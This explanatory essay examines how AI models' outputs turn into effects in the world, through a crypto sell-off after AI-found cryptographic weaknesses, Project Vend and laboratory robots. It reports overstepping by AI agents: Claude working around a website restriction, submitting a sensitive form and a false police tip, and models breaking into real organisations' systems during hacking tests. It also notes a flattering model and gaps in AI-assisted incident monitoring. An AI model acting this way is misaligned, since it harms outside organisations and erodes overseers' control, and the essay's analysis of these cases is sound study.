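Users who campaigned for the return of ChatGPT-4o were responding to conversations they had chosen to have. OpenAI had given the model its audience, and it set off the protest by withdrawing the model, partly to move people to one that flattered them less often. There was no control group, so nobody knows how many users would have protested the loss of any familiar product.

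Yudkowsky and Soares mention two cases on If Anyone Builds It in which a language model brought people together. In one, hundreds of people turned up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. The crowd was an effect of a model's text, but Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the model wasn't trying to gather anyone. In the other, AI agents planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it. Those invitations look like actions, since the point of an invitation is to get people to come. In both cases, hearing that there was something to see was enough to bring people there.

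### A mathematical finding and a falling market

In July 2026 the model Claude Mythos Preview found a stronger attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that was meant to withstand quantum computers. Researchers at Anthropic had set the model to look for weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack didn't affect any system in use. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

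A second case had much larger effects. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls the discovery new and valid, and says it concerns algorithms now in use but poses no immediate threat.

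*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of confusing signals. On Monday, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the newer cryptographic standards, but independent experts called the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for a faster move to those standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies, and eight large technology companies backed the call. The prices of cryptocurrencies, which depend on cryptography, had already collapsed before this joint statement.

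Bitcoin traded at about $61,000 the day before the NSA's warning. On Friday evening it fell by about 10% in half an hour. By Saturday morning, cryptocurrencies had lost $203 billion in value in 24 hours, according to *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (Berkowitz, 2026). The joint statement assuring the public that it faced no immediate threat came later that day. Bitcoin, which had fallen as low as about $41,400, then recovered to $44,600, according to a Chinese news report, *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

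The models affected the market through the actions of many people. Researchers at the two companies told officials, the officials issued a warning without details, and traders sold. Many of the traders had borrowed to invest, and falling prices forced more than 500,000 of them to sell more. Rumours made things worse, and OpenAI researchers denied an investor's claim that the company had found a way for ordinary computers to match quantum computers on the mathematics involved. There is no public evidence that AI has broken Bitcoin's cryptography.

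Anthropic and OpenAI test their models' cryptographic abilities, so the models probably produced these findings by searching for weaknesses. Nothing suggests that any model was trying to move the price of Bitcoin, which depended on what officials chose to announce and how traders reacted. The traders saw hardly any of the mathematics. They learned little more than whether something now in use was weak, but that was enough to make them sell.

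No one can say how much of the fall the findings themselves caused. A false rumour might have started a similar fall in a market with so much borrowed money. If human mathematicians had made the same discovery, the NSA would presumably have issued much the same warning.

Traders reacted to the discovery within days, but its slower effects may last longer. Within months, Anthropic and OpenAI sped up their plans to move their own systems to the newer cryptography. They had planned to take several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. The British agency kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems. These differences in speed are roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of institutions.

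### Websites and other organisations' computers

When a scaffold sends a model's output to another program, the output can take effect without a person agreeing to it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In one group of cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted, and in others it worked around a restriction. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and informed the agencies and the White House.

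In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Here the model wrote the text of a form, which a tool and the police's own server then transmitted. A false tip could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at someone, but only if a person believed it. It is unclear whether the model chose the tip to have an effect. It may have filled in the form because that is usually how one gets to the end of a web page, with no expectation about what the police would do.

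Tests of hacking ability have caused more serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic builds into its generally released models.

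In four other incidents, Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told during tests that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in a similar incident in July 2026, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

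In such tests, a model has a goal in its prompt and gets results back after each step, so many of its outputs are probably actions aimed at that goal. The harm to outsiders is harder to classify. Suppose a director tells an actor that she is on a film set, and she smashes a window in what is actually somebody's house. She broke the window on purpose, but she didn't choose to damage a home. If the models in the four incidents believed what they were told in the tests, they were in much the same position, though that would have made no difference to the organisations whose systems they entered.

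Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and the UK institute no longer provides it as standard in its hacking tests. Such limits take effect quickly once someone imposes them, but both testers acted after the models had affected outsiders.

### Paid work and a small shop

A system that works through software can also produce work that people would pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests this by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

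That is a sixteenfold rise in about a year, though the best agent still falls short on more than half of the projects. The index measures what an agent can deliver when someone else has already found the client, written the brief and gathered the files. The agent's work goes to graders, so a high score doesn't mean that it has changed anything for a customer or taken a job from a freelancer. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the index measures capability, while the power to change the market for freelance work depends on how many clients start to use such agents.

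In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in an experiment called Project Vend. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but it also sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and customers talked it into giving discounts. After about a month, the shop had lost money. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools for tracking costs mostly avoided selling at a loss.

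The model produced the prices and orders to run the shop, so all of them, including the bad ones, are good candidates for actions. Helpers from Andon Labs did the physical work, such as restocking the shelves on request. They had agreed to this before the experiment began, and the model also started with money, premises and a building full of curious customers. The shop is therefore good evidence that a program can direct people who have already agreed to help, but much weaker evidence that it could recruit them or start a business by itself.

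### Laboratories and robots

In a laboratory, a program's output can move liquids, heat a sample or start a measurement without manual work. *Embodied Science* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the systems built so far and finds two main kinds. Systems such as AI Co-scientist and Robin reason about the scientific literature and propose hypotheses, but people carry out the experiments. Robotic platforms such as A-Lab and RoboChem carry out experiments themselves, usually within a narrow range that people define in advance.

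A robotic platform of the second kind runs in a closed loop. It performs an experiment, measures the result and uses a statistical method to choose the next one. Suppose a reaction yields 30% of the desired product at 40°C, 50% at 60°C and 42% at 80°C. A program that fits a curve to these results will predict the best yield at a little over 60°C and try that next. This choice is an action because the program makes it for the yield it should produce, and it has a direct physical effect. A fairly simple optimiser is therefore a clearer case of acting in the world than most chatbots. However, the researchers set the goal and decide what the program may vary.

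Zhuang and colleagues think that these platforms understand little of what they do. When an experiment fails, they adjust the settings without checking whether the hypothesis was wrong. Some newer systems, including Coscientist and ChemAgents, use a language model to plan the work and direct the equipment. According to Zhuang and colleagues, this has made experiments easier to design and control, but the systems still treat each task separately and don't build on their findings over long periods.

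Yudkowsky and Soares argue that software now holds robots back more than hardware does. They point to recent progress from training robot-controlling AI in simulations that run faster than real time. The review is less encouraging about the hardware. Most laboratory robots have arms fixed in place or mounted on rails, and they work only with the layout their builders planned for. It takes people a lot of work to develop, calibrate and maintain these robots, and to fix procedures when the equipment changes. Mobile robots that carry samples between instruments address the problem of fixed layouts, and testing procedures on a virtual copy of the laboratory reduces the work people have to do.

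Physical processes also take time. If each round of an experiment takes six hours, 100 consecutive rounds take 25 days, no matter how fast the program chooses each one. A laboratory can shorten this by running experiments side by side, but only if it has the equipment and later experiments don't depend on earlier results.

### What case reports can't settle

Reports of incidents depend on somebody looking for them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three of the four break-ins. The fourth was in a set of records that also involved internet access but that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic filter flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring if Claude recognises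 such behaviour reliably, but an incident that looked harmless to Claude could have gone unnoticed.

These figures don't give a reliable rate of incidents. Four incidents in 481 million records is a tiny share, but many of those records come from tests in which the model had no chance to reach a real system. The UK institute's 9 runs out of 43 (about 21%) come from a hacking task with internet access and without the usual safeguards, so they don't predict how often a released model would do something similar for an ordinary user. Developers' reports also aren't a random sample. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

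A single record also can't establish why a model produced an output. To find out whether Claude sent the false tip to influence the police, researchers would have to repeat the task with something changed. For example, they could tell the model that the form was disconnected, or offer it another way to finish, and see whether it still sent a tip. In the persuasion trials, researchers can likewise vary the instructions and compare groups. But the market crash and the campaign for ChatGPT-4o happened only once, and nobody can rerun them without the model.

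Failures are equally hard to interpret. The shop's losses in 2025 came from one model with a particular set of tools, and newer models did better within months. To find out whether a current system could run a shop or would misuse a website, a developer has to test it with the access it will have in use.
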